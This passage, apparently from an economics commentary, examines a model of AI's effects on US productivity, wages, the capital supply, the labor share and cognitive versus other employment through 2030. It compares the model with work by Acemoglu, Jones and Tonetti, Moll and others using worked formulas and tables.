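| TFP gain by Hulten's theorem, log points | 0.0072 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| TFP gain by the fuller formula, log points | 0.0067 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
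| TFP above the no-AI path, including new ideas | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The top two rows show why the approximation gets worse as the gains grow. In the extreme scenario, the instances that AI performs start at 18 percent of all spending, and their share drops toward 12.8 percent as they get cheaper. The last part of the cost saving therefore applies to less spending than the first part. Hulten's theorem applies the whole cost saving of 0.80 to the original 18 percent, but the average share along the way is about 15.3 percent, which gives a gain of 0.153 × 0.80 = 0.122. The theorem overstates the gain by about 7 percent in the modest scenario, 11 percent in the substantial one and 18 percent in the extreme one.

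GDP rises more than TFP in all three scenarios, by 8.3 percent against 3.1 in the substantial one, because the economy also adds capital.

### Automation and augmentation count the same

The automation share, ψ, appears in neither formula, because the model gives automation and augmentation the same gain per instance. TFP would therefore be the same whether AI automated all the work it was used for or none of it. The automation share does affect who receives the gain and how much capital the economy adds.

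This does not follow from an economic law. A higher ψ would raise TFP if automating an instance saved more than augmenting it, because nobody had to wait for the worker, and would lower TFP if unsupervised AI made expensive mistakes.

The reinstatement ratio doesn't appear in the formulas either. Korinek and colleagues assume that each new task replaces an old one that capital already performs, and that it has the same unit cost as the work people still do, so new tasks add nothing to productivity. They had to make some assumption about new tasks because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, a longer list of tasks can easily reduce output in a weak-link model, where every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by allowing only new procedures for old tasks. In their example, people have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

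Jones and Tonetti also have a result that seems to contradict the formula above. If machines improve gradually, a firm hands a task over to them at the moment when machine and worker cost the same, and so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterward, because the task now belongs to something that improves quickly. They estimate that capital's productivity at its tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. If the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, they calculate, 87 percent of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. (Both numbers depend on which tasks became automated in which year, and for that they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they themselves call heroic.)

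In the Anthropic Institute's model, by contrast, an instance of a task can switch from an unaided worker to AI and immediately become 0.80 log points cheaper. The two results are consistent if firms adopt AI long after it becomes cheaper. This is a reasonable description of slow diffusion, but it implies that in January 2030 of the extreme scenario, people still perform 40 percent of the instances of affected tasks without AI, although AI would cut the cost of each by more than half. That is strange because the model includes no reason for firms to forgo the savings.

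### The same theorem in Acemoglu's hands

Daron Acemoglu, who commented on the draft, had already used Hulten's theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to argue that AI's effect would be small, raising TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

The main inputs to Acemoglu's estimate appear in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. About 20 percent of US job tasks are exposed to AI. Firms could profitably hand over 23 percent of those tasks to AI within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision. The average saving on the tasks handed over is 27 percent of labor costs. The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0124. Multiplying this by labor's share of costs, which is a little over one half in Acemoglu's calculation, gives the 0.66 percent productivity gain.

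These inputs to the best-known skeptical estimate are close to those of the modest scenario, the paper's mildest. In that scenario, m is also 0.20, d is 0.20 instead of 0.23, and a gain of 0.30 log points is a cost saving of 26 percent. Its somewhat higher labor share, 0.60, makes up for its lower diffusion. The resulting TFP gains are about the same, at 0.66 percent for Acemoglu and 0.67 percent for the modest scenario before new ideas, but Acemoglu allows ten years for a gain that the modest scenario reaches by January 2030. MIT reports Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, and the modest scenario has 1.6 percent.

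Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high. The early trials of AI mostly covered easy-to-learn tasks with a clear measure of success. Much of the work AI would reach later is harder, because the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this, he puts the ten-year gain below 0.53 percent. In the model's terms, a should fall as md rises. Instead, a stays flat in the modest scenario and rises in the other two. AI has improved a great deal since those early trials, which is a good reason for a to rise, but a user who finds Acemoglu's argument convincing would have to lower a by hand.

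Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and did the same kind of calculation with different numbers. According to Jones and Tonetti, their estimate was 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu. The gap is good support for Korinek and colleagues' view that much of the disagreement about AI comes from differences in a few inputs.

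But everybody who uses this method will miss the value of entirely new products. Acemoglu says the theorem works as long as AI's effects come from cost savings and productivity gains at the level of tasks. If AI's main contribution turned out to be products nobody can make today, there would be no existing spending to multiply by a cost saving.

### How weak are the weak links?

The evidence behind the paper's σ of 0.5 is thin. Korinek and colleagues take the value from a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who assumed it based on a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum. Humlum estimated substitution between three broad groups of occupations, which is very different from substitution between individual performances of a task. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates are above 1, citing work on occupations by Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel (2019).

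Jones and Tonetti choose a lower value, 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labor. When capital gets cheaper, firms can buy more of the tasks that capital already performs, and they can move further tasks from workers to machines. The elasticity measured in these studies includes both responses, but σ includes only the first, so the measured elasticity should be an upper bound on σ. One survey of these studies finds an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. By this reasoning, 0.5 is near the top of the plausible range for σ, and values above 1 look very unlikely.

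They also look at what happened to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If tasks were easy to substitute, such a collapse in the price of computing should have drawn spending toward it. (The share did rise in the late 1990s. That doesn't refute the argument, because computers were also taking on new tasks at the time, which pushes their share up.)

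Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 has little effect on TFP in 2030, changing the gain in the extreme scenario from 0.115 to 0.122. Values above 1 would matter more, and a σ of 2 would give a gain of 0.199. The effect of σ is limited because AI performs only 30 percent of labor's task instances and the saving on each is finite. If AI did those instances for free, σ would matter a great deal. TFP could then rise by at most 33 percent with σ at 0.3 and 49 percent with σ at 0.5, but without limit with σ at 1 or above.

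Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI developers' growth forecasts largely to how seriously economists take weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry did, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

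In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, although σ is only slightly higher than in Jones and Tonetti's model. Weak links alone therefore can't explain why growth in their model stays slow for decades. Their automation builds up from historical rates, while in the extreme scenario AI takes over 27 percent of the economy's labor tasks by 2030. Over a horizon this short, economists and AI optimists who disagree about TFP mostly disagree about m, d and a. Weak links become decisive later, once AI has made most of the tasks it can do very cheap.

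### Contracts reviewed with and without AI

The model also applies its σ of 0.5 to two ways of doing the same job, such as reviewing a contract with AI and reviewing it by hand, but none of the evidence on σ concerns choices of this kind. In the extreme scenario, at unchanged wages and rental rates, an AI-assisted or automated review costs 45 percent as much as a manual one. Suppose clients would buy 150 reviews that use AI for every 100 manual ones if the two cost the same. At the new prices, they buy about 224 for every 100 manual ones. They still pay more than twice as much for each manual review, and the manual reviews limit the value of the cheaper ones.

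If AI performed every instance of every affected task, the TFP gain would be 0.034 in the modest scenario, 0.074 in the substantial one and 0.208 in the extreme one. These gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.7 times those in the model. Incomplete diffusion reduces the gain most, proportionally, in the modest scenario, because AI performs only a fifth of the instances there.

The assumption of a low elasticity is easier to defend if the contracts themselves differ. A law firm might use AI for standard leases and review an unusual merger agreement by hand, and a client who needs the merger agreement can't use more leases instead. The assumption makes much less sense if another firm reviews identical leases by hand because it hasn't bought the software yet.

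The user sets the path of d, so adoption doesn't respond to the size of the saving. Raising a from 0.45 to 0.80 in the substantial scenario gives firms a much stronger reason to use AI, but AI still performs 40 percent of the instances of affected tasks. Anyone who expects larger savings to speed up adoption has to raise d as well.

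## How the gains are divided between wages and capital

In the substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by about 3 percent. How much of that gain goes to workers as a higher wage, and how much to the owners of capital as a higher rental rate, depends heavily on how easily the economy can add machines, buildings and computers, a factor that has little to do with AI's abilities.

### One gain and two prices

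In a simple example, an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then lets the same workers and capital produce 103.24, the substantial scenario's gain by Hulten's theorem. If the rental rate of capital doesn't change, the owners still get 40, so the workers get 63.24 and the wage rises 5.4 percent. If the rental rate rises 4.5 percent, the owners get 41.80 and the workers get 61.44, so the wage rises only 2.4 percent. If the rental rate rises 8.1 percent, the owners get the whole gain, and any larger rise reduces the wage below its original level.

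In the notation of Korinek and colleagues, the rule is

0.6 × Δ ln w + 0.4 × Δ ln r ≈ Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × mda

so every extra percent on the rental rate lowers the wage by 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds of a percent.

The amount of capital doesn't appear in this rule. If the economy adds machines, output rises, but to a first approximation their owners receive all of the extra output as rent. More capital helps workers only because it keeps the rental rate down.

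The rule depends on constant returns (doubling all inputs doubles output) and competition. The model does not include companies with enough market power to charge well above their costs. If an AI company had such power, its profits would take part of the gain, and wages and the rental rate could both rise by less than the rule implies.

### How much capital the economy adds

The model's supply of capital is one line:

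Δ ln K = ε × Δ ln r

K is the capital stock and ε the capital supply elasticity, which the paper sets at 3. (Measured against a rental rate of 11.5 percent, a one-point rise in the net return is a rise of almost 9 percent, which brings forth about 26 percent more capital.)

At ε = 0, the capital stock stays on its no-AI path however much firms bid for it. In the paper's equations, with the substantial scenario's inputs, workers who move freely between occupations and no contribution from new ideas, the rental rate then rises 21 percent, the wage falls 10 percent and output per worker rises only 2.4 percent. At ε = ∞, investors supply any amount of capital at the old rental rate, as they might for a small country that borrows on world markets. With the same inputs, the wage then rises 5.3 percent and output per worker rises 10.8 percent. AI's abilities and firms' use of it are the same in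 both cases.

The upward-sloping schedule comes from *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022). In textbook models, one immortal family does all the saving, and in the long run it will hold any amount of capital as long as the return matches its impatience. *Uneven Growth* instead has many households that sometimes lose their fortunes, for example because an investment fails or an heir spends everything, so some are always rebuilding their wealth from wages. When automation makes capital more important relative to labor, households have to build up wealth faster, which they do only if the return is higher.

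Some evidence supports this. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although the return on safe government bonds fell. Automation may not be the only cause, since higher markups or lower taxes on capital would also raise investors' returns.

### Three forces on the labor share

AI changes the labor share in three ways, and the substantial scenario is a convenient place to see their sizes.

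AI automates 9 percent of labor's tasks, which had accounted for $5.40 of every $100 spent in the economy. All of that spending shifts to capital, even if automation saves only a little. New tasks return a quarter of it to labor, so the labor share falls from 60 percent to just under 56 percent.

Spending then shifts back toward the work people still do. An automated instance costs 36 percent less than before, but buyers take only about 25 percent more of it because tasks are complements. Spending on the automated instances therefore falls from 5.4 to 4.3 dollars. The other 1.1 dollars go to labor's remaining tasks, which are now relatively expensive, and this raises the labor share to 57 percent.

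The rental rate of capital also ends up 4.6 percent higher, for trucks and office buildings as well as for the computers that run AI. Buyers cut back on capital's tasks by only about half that percentage, so they spend more on them in total. This brings the labor share back down to 56.1 percent.

| Labor share in January 2030, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
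| After tasks move to capital, less new tasks | 59.4 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| After spending shifts back to labor's tasks | 59.6 | 57.0 | 49.1 |
| After the rental rate rises | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The last row is the paper's result, and the rows above it follow from the same equation. In the extreme scenario, the shift of spending back toward labor amounts to more than five points because the automated work has become so cheap. This is the same weak-link effect that held down the TFP gain, but here it benefits workers.

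Augmentation affects the division between wages and capital only through the rental rate. If AI augmented workers on every instance it touched in the substantial scenario and automated nothing, the labor share would be 59.7 percent and the wage would be 4.1 percent above its no-AI path. Output per worker would rise only 4.6 percent, about half as much as with the scenario's own automation share. TFP is the same in both cases, but automation produces a larger GDP because it requires far more capital (14 percent more, compared with 4 percent under augmentation), which people must save to fund. The larger GDP therefore shouldn't be read as a larger benefit from the technology.

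### The substantial scenario, step by step

Korinek and colleagues give the exact solution in what they call Proposition 1. It is easiest to follow as a budget. With σ at 0.5, the shares of all spending that go to capital and to labor are

capital's share = [0.4 + 0.6 × ψmd × (e^(−a/2) − ρ)] × e^(Δ ln r / 2)

labor's share = 0.6 × [1 − md × (1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−a/2))] × e^(Δ ln w / 2)

The scenario has md = 0.12, a = 0.45, ψ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.25. Substituting these values gives 0.4296 × e^(Δ ln r / 2) for capital and 0.5559 × e^(Δ ln w / 2) for labor.

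If neither price changed, the two shares would add up to 98.5 percent. The missing 1.5 percent reflects the cost AI saved. All spending has to go to somebody, so the wage or the rental rate must rise until the total is 100 percent. This is the exact version of the rule about the two prices. It gives one wage for each possible rental rate, and the higher the rental rate, the lower the wage.

The market for capital determines which pair of wage and rental rate the economy gets. Output per worker is the wage divided by the labor share, so its log change is the wage's log change minus the labor share's. The capital that firms want is capital's share of that output divided by the rental rate. The capital that savers supply rises by three times as much as the rental rate, in log terms. One can therefore find the equilibrium by trying pairs of prices until firms want as much capital as savers supply.

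| Rise in the rental rate, log points | Extra capital firms want, log points | Extra capital savers supply, log points | Wage against the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.174 | 0 | +5.3% |
| 0.0447 | 0.134 | 0.134 | +1.7% |
| 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.300 | −2.7% |

At the old rental rate, firms want much more additional capital, but savers supply none. If the rate rose by 0.100 log points, savers would supply much more than firms want. Supply matches demand when the rate rises by 0.0447 log points, or 4.6 percent, which raises the net return from 6.5 to 7.0 percent. Capital's share of income is then 0.4296 × e^0.0224 = 0.439, so labor's share is 56.1 percent. The wage is 1.7 percent above its no-AI path, and output per worker is up 0.017 + 0.068 = 0.085 log points, or 8.9 percent.

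Workers therefore get about a third of the raise they would have had with unlimited capital.

(The paper's own figures differ slightly. New ideas bring the wage gain to 1.9 percent. The average wage in its main results is up 2.1 percent, because there the two groups of occupations have separate wages. GDP is up 8.3 percent and not 8.9, since some displaced workers are still looking for jobs.)

### When the average wage falls

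In the model, the average wage at a fixed rental rate rises with the cost saving, mda, and does not depend on how many tasks workers lose to AI. Displacement lowers the average wage only by raising demand for capital, and so the rental rate. Workers who lose tasks to machines can do other work in a richer economy if plenty of capital arrives to meet that demand. Otherwise, everyone, including those workers, has to work with scarce, expensive capital.

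So for any set of AI assumptions there is a lowest ε at which the average wage doesn't fall. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula:

ε* ≈ (1 / 0.6) × [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ) / a − (1 − σ))]

The threshold depends mainly on (1 − ρ) / a, the net loss of tasks relative to the saving on each. It falls with more new tasks or a bigger saving, and, for the values in the scenarios, it rises with more automation. It doesn't depend on the affected mass or the diffusion share. To this approximation, doubling the use of AI doubles the change in the wage but can't turn a rise into a fall.

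Solving the exact equations for a wage change of zero gives a break-even ε of about 1.7 for the substantial scenario and 2.1 for the extreme one. The approximate formula gives 1.3 and 1.0, which wrongly makes the extreme scenario look safer for wages. Scale matters once AI performs 30 percent of all labor tasks, and the paper's ε of 3 exceeds the break-even value by less than the formula suggests.

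Korinek and colleagues also rerun the two scenarios in full, with unemployment and new ideas, at other values of ε.

| Capital supply elasticity (ε) | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial** | | | | |
| Average wage, % from no-AI path | −1.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| GDP, % from no-AI path | +6.4 | +8.3 | +9.1 | +10.0 |
| Net return on capital, % | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Labor share, % | 55.1 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
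| **Extreme** | | | | |
| Average wage, % from no-AI path | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
| GDP, % from no-AI path | +21.3 | +32.4 | +37.2 | +43.3 |
| Net return on capital, % | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Labor share, % | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |

In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls a long way and GDP rises a lot whatever ε is. But the average wage ranges from 9.2 percent below its no-AI path to 30.1 percent above it depending on ε, even with identical assumptions about AI. The scenario's 9.7 percent wage gain therefore reflects the choice of ε at least as much as a view about AI.

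Errors in ε also have asymmetric effects. In the extreme scenario, lowering ε from 3 to 1 reduces the average wage by 19 points, while raising it to 6 adds fewer than 9.

### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they replace workers but barely raise productivity. An example is a phone menu that replaces a receptionist and saves the company a few cents a call. The receptionist's whole wage goes to capital, and there is hardly any saving to share.

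The substantial scenario isn't far from this. Suppose each use of AI saved 0.14 log points, as in the trial with customer-support agents, instead of the scenario's 0.45. With everything else unchanged, TFP would rise only 1.0 percent. But the rental rate would still rise 4.4 percent, because AI would take over just as many tasks and firms would need nearly as much capital to perform them. The average wage would be 1.7 percent below its no-AI path. With this scenario's automation and new tasks, and ε = 3, the wage would rise only if each use saved at least about 0.29 log points.

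GDP gives no warning of this. Output per worker would still be up 6.6 percent, nearly all of it from added capital.

The paper's own illustration differs slightly in that it keeps the gain of 0.45, which is well above so-so. It combines this gain with the extreme scenario's automation share, lack of new tasks and slow re-employment, and with an ε of 1. GDP then rises 7.2 percent, while workers' total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Scarce capital and heavy displacement can evidently reduce workers' total pay even when the technology is good.

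### Whether capital catches up in the end

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, argued that the average wage can't fall in the long run if returns to scale are constant, markets are competitive and the interest rate doesn't change. For an economy with one kind of good, the proof is short. Total wages are output minus the payments to capital. Better technology raises output from the same inputs. Any capital that firms add costs exactly what it contributes to output, so adding it doesn't change total wages, and the whole gain from the technology goes to workers. This is the rule about the two prices with the rental rate fixed.

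With many kinds of goods, there is an extra condition for average wages to rise. In the published version of *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), they rise if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, and the paper notes that the data support this. The Anthropic Institute's model meets the condition automatically because it has only one final good. The condition might not hold in an actual shortage of AI chips.

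This result holds for workers on average, but some groups can still lose badly unless they can change occupation or receive transfers.

Caselli and Manning found that a rising interest rate could lower wages, but called this a "hypothetical possibility" because in most standard models the interest rate depends on growth and on people's patience, and they saw no reason for technology to make anyone less patient. Moll and his co-authors have since shown that the rate could rise without greater impatience, because people are constantly rebuilding lost wealth. Their numerical example attributes the rise in the US capital share from 34.5 to 43 percent between 1980 and 2014 to automation that made the affected tasks 30 percent cheaper. In the example, the return on wealth rises permanently from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, and mean wages are 3 percent lower in 2020 and 1 percent lower in the long run.

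The two papers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the return to capital goes back to normal. Korinek and colleagues treat the squeeze on wages as temporary, yet they borrow their capital supply schedule from a paper in which that schedule slopes upward permanently. Someone who accepts that paper's argument for the schedule has no particular reason to expect the squeeze to end.

Even if it does end, that could take a long time. In a model by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), where only capitalists and skilled workers save, automation lowers real wages at first and eventually raises them, but the increase can take generations to arrive.

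### Is an elasticity of 3 reasonable?

Moll and colleagues state their elasticity in different units, with a one-point rise in the net return leading to about 50 percent more capital in the long run. Multiplying 50 by the rental rate of 0.115 gives an ε of about 6. Korinek and colleagues halve this to 3 because much of the evidence suggests a less elastic supply, and because the scenarios cover three and a half years, while the economy in *Uneven Growth* takes decades to reach its long run.

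Halving is a rough way to adjust a value that applies over decades to a period of three and a half years, and the paper acknowledges that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. It justifies the higher value by arguing that automated cognitive work runs mostly on computing power, which investors finance in a world market and companies can build in a year or two.

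The amounts involved weaken that defense somewhat. On the no-AI path, capital is worth about 3.5 years of output. By January 2030 it is 13.8 percent above that path in the substantial scenario, a difference of half a year's output, or roughly $16 trillion. In the extreme scenario it is 56.3 percent higher, a difference of almost two years' output, or $66 trillion. Without AI, the economy would invest about 24 percent of GDP a year, mostly to replace capital that wears out. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra output from AI before 2030 adds up to less than half a year's GDP, too little to fund the added capital. Americans would have to consume far less, or foreigners would have to lend enormous sums.

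The model has no saving decisions, so it doesn't show whether either is feasible. Korinek and colleagues say they don't need to specify how output divides between consumption and investment, partly because some of the capital may come from abroad. It is reasonable to expect foreign investment to provide more capital than Americans alone would save. But the United States is a large economy, and other countries will want computers at the same time, which may limit how much capital it can draw from abroad. If foreigners pay for the capital, they also receive the income from it, so GDP will overstate what Americans gain.

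The model probably makes the problem look worse than it is because it doesn't separate computing power from other capital, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A data center's chips therefore depreciate at 5 percent a year, the average for all buildings and machines. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that an AI chip loses value mainly because next year's model is better, and that investors need compensation for the loss. If chips lose 25 percent a year, their yearly rental rate is 6.5 + 25 = 31.5 percent of their value, rather than 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 percent. In the substantial scenario, AI replaces a dollar of yearly pay with about 64 cents of yearly rent. That is the rent on about $5.50 of capital at the lower rate, but on only about $2 at the higher one. The economy would need a much smaller stock of capital to automate the same work, although it would have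 to replace that stock every few years.

Fast depreciation also makes the cost of chips less sensitive to the return investors demand. A one-percentage-point rise in the net return adds 9 percent to the rental rate of average capital and 3 percent to that of chips. Both effects favor a high ε for computing power. But Albrecht notes that the supply of capital slopes upward if each further round of investment goods costs more to produce. That seems likely for chip factories and power plants.

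The other admitted gap, which works against wages, is that the model has no equation linking the return on capital to economic growth. In most growth models, people who expect to be much richer soon need a higher return to persuade them to save now. In the long-run formula in *Uneven Growth*, the return rises with the growth rate, one for one if households have the simplest standard preferences. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP growth is 13 percentage points above normal, but the net return rises by less than two. The formula doesn't imply that the return should rise by the full 13 points, because it describes growth that lasts forever. But Korinek and colleagues say the link could raise the return substantially, and they plan to include it in a later version.

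A small rise in the net return on capital would erase the gain in the average wage. With free movement of workers and no new ideas, the net return in 2030 is 7.0 percent in the substantial scenario and 8.7 percent in the extreme one. The wage gain disappears if those returns reach 7.3 and 9.3 percent. These differences of 0.3 and about 0.7 points are no larger than the changes that Moll and his co-authors find in the return on wealth since 1980. With a different treatment of capital, the labor share would still fall, but the average wage might easily not rise.

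## Why cognitive jobs shrink and other jobs grow

How easily the economy adds capital strongly affects the average wage, but in the model it doesn't affect how demand for workers is divided among occupations. That division depends on how much work AI takes over from people and on which occupations fall into each of the two groups.

### Who counts as cognitive

The official US classification sorts civilian jobs into 22 major groups. Korinek and colleagues count twelve of them as cognitive: management, business and finance, computing and mathematics, architecture and engineering, science, community and social service, law, education, arts and media, healthcare practitioners and technicians, sales, and office support. These twelve groups made up 62.4 percent of employment in 2025. The other ten, with 37.6 percent, are healthcare support, protective service, food preparation, building and grounds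 maintenance, personal care, farming, construction and mining, installation and repair, production, and transportation.

This division between cognitive and other groups fits outside data well. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) compares the same 22 groups using Edward Felten and colleagues' index of exposure to language models. All twelve cognitive groups score above the average occupation, and the other ten score below it.

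The model's split between cognitive and other workers gives implausible results for particular jobs. Healthcare practitioners, who include registered nurses, only just count as cognitive workers, at 0.12 standard deviations above average compared with 1.45 for computing. Nursing assistants on the same ward belong to healthcare support, which falls in the other group. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, and everyone else earns 33.6 percent more. Taken literally, this means the assistants' pay rises about 50 percent relative to the nurses'.

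The border also undercuts Anthropic's own example of displaced coders becoming nurses. In the equations, such a coder hasn't changed groups at all. She has moved from one shrinking occupation to another, at the same wage. (Cashiers and mail carriers are cognitive too, as sales and office workers.)

### How many people each group needs

When workers can move freely and all earn the same wage, the cognitive employment target is easiest to find by starting with workers in other jobs.

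AI doesn't make a roofer any faster, so the price of roofing follows the roofer's wage. A richer economy wants more roofs, in proportion to its output. A higher wage makes roofs more expensive, and each extra percent reduces demand by half a percent because the elasticity across tasks, σ, is 0.5. For other occupations as a whole, then,

ln(ℓ*_N / ℓ_N) = Δ ln(Y/L) − σ × Δ ln w

where ℓ*_N is the target, ℓ_N is employment before AI, Y/L is output per worker and w is the common wage. In the substantial scenario, leaving out new ideas, output per worker is 0.085 log points above its no-AI path and the wage 0.017. The target therefore rises by 0.085 − 0.5 × 0.017 = 0.0765 log points, or about 8 percent. In the extreme scenario the two inputs are about 0.36 and 0.06, and the target rises 39 percent.

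AI doesn't change the size of the labor force in the model, so every worker the other occupations gain has to come from the cognitive ones. The other occupations have 0.376 / 0.624 = 0.60 times as many workers as the cognitive ones, so cognitive employment falls 0.60 percent for each percent that other employment rises. Cognitive employment falls by about 5 percent in the substantial scenario and 23 percent in the extreme one.

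The same targets also follow directly from the assumptions about AI, without knowing output or wages:

ℓ*_N / ℓ_N = 1 / (1 − x), where x = md × [1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−a/2)]

Here x is the share of labor's original work that no longer needs workers. In the extreme scenario, of every 100 instances AI performs, it does 90 without a worker, and no new tasks replace them. The other 10 take a worker 45 percent as long as before, but buyers want 49 percent more of them because they are cheaper. Those 10 then need as much labor as 6.7 instances did before (10 × 0.45 × 1.49), so the work of 93.3 instances is gone. AI performs 30 percent of all instances, so x is 0.30 × 0.933 = 28 percent. The same labor force spreads over the remaining 72 percent of the work, and each kind of work that remains employs 1 / 0.72 = 1.39 times as many people.

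In the extreme scenario, AI removes 45 percent of all cognitive work (0.28 / 0.624), but the cognitive group's target falls by only 23 percent because many displaced workers move into the cognitive work that remains.

This is also why it matters where the paper draws the line between the two groups. Healthcare practitioners, who are roughly 6 percent of employment, count as cognitive workers. If the paper had put them in the other group and left AI's reach unchanged, the cognitive target in the extreme scenario would fall about 30 percent instead of 23. AI would take over the same amount of work, but growth in nursing would no longer offset losses elsewhere in the cognitive group, so more people would have to move from one group to the other.

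| Percent, January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's original work that no longer needs workers (x) | 1.3 | 7.4 | 28.0 |
| Target for other occupations, against employment before AI | +1.3 | +7.9 | +38.9 |
| Target for cognitive occupations, against employment before AI | −0.8 | −4.8 | −23.4 |
| Simulated cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |

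The last row contains the paper's headline figures. They are smaller than the targets partly because they are measured from mid-2026, when AI has already lowered the cognitive target by 0.5 percent in the substantial scenario and 0.8 percent in the extreme one. The rest of the difference comes from two opposing effects. Cognitive workers end up earning less than the common wage, so firms keep more of them. But unemployed people produce nothing, and a smaller economy needs less cognitive work.

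Employment in other occupations is much further from its target. In the substantial scenario, it grows only 4.6 percent by 2030, because many of the people who would fill these jobs are still looking for work.

### A wage that falls too slowly

The targets assume one wage for everyone. In the simulation, each group has its own wage, and the cognitive wage adjusts slowly. The calculation runs month by month.

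The model starts from the market-clearing wage, at which firms would employ everyone attached to cognitive work, meaning current employees plus any unemployed former ones beyond the normal number. Without AI, this equals the common wage. As AI takes over tasks, the market-clearing wage falls below the common wage, because firms will keep the same number of people on less work only if wages are lower.

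The wage that firms actually pay moves part of the way there. If g is the log gap between the cognitive wage and the common wage, and g^c is the gap that would clear the market,

g this month = ξ^(1/12) × g last month + (1 − ξ^(1/12)) × g^c this month

The wage rigidity, ξ, is the fraction of the gap between the actual wage and the market-clearing wage that remains after a year. The paper sets it at 0.5, so the gap closes by 5.6 percent each month. If the market-clearing wage suddenly dropped 0.20 log points below the common wage and stayed there, the actual wage would be 0.10 below the common wage after one year and 0.15 below it after two. In the scenarios, the actual wage never catches up because AI keeps spreading and the market-clearing wage keeps falling.

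Next, firms compare the workers they have with the workers they want at the wage they are paying. Suppose a company has 1,000 cognitive employees and wants 985. In normal times about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month, so around six leave on their own and the company doesn't replace them. It lays off the other nine. (More than half of normal quitting depends on how easy it is to find another job, so quits dry up just when firms could use them.)

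In the substantial scenario, quits should cover nearly all of the reduction, because cognitive employment falls 3.9 percent in three and a half years, while more than 7 percent of workers normally quit each year. Employers can shrink mostly by hiring less, and unemployment rises because people who quit find fewer openings. In the extreme scenario, the target for cognitive employment falls by about 12 percent of the group's original size during 2029 alone, or 1 percent a month. Quits can't cover a reduction that fast, so firms have to lay people off.

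The partial adjustment comes from *Real Wage Rigidities and the New Keynesian Model* (2007) by Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí, who used it to study the trade-off central banks face between stabilizing inflation and output. Korinek and colleagues apply it to the discount on cognitive work instead of the wage itself. If the common wage rises, cognitive workers get the whole increase at once, and only their discount adjusts slowly.

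The model treats layoffs as job rationing, an idea from Pascal Michaillat's *Do Matching Frictions Explain Unemployment? Not in Bad Times* (2012). When the wage is too high for firms to hire everyone who wants a job, some people remain jobless however efficiently they search. A better job board would therefore do little for laid-off accountants as a group, because they need a lower wage or a different occupation.

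### What the rigidity changes

The paper reruns the extreme scenario at four values of ξ.

| Extreme scenario, January 2030 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.75 | ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for half the wage gap to close | none | 1 year | 2.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Cognitive wage, % from no-AI path | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | +2.8 |
| Wage in other occupations, % from no-AI path | +70.1 | +33.6 | +25.8 | +21.1 |
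| Cognitive employment, % since mid-2026 | −1.3 | −21.5 | −25.9 | −28.5 |
| Cognitive unemployment, % | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.1 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| GDP, % from no-AI path | +36.6 | +32.4 | +30.5 | +29.2 |

With the same AI, cognitive unemployment could be 2.6 percent or 24 percent. The extreme scenario's famous "nearly one in five" depends on how fast pay adjusts as much as on anything about the technology. (In the substantial scenario less is at stake. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the cognitive wage from 0.3 percent below its no-AI path to 1.4 percent above, and cognitive unemployment from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.)

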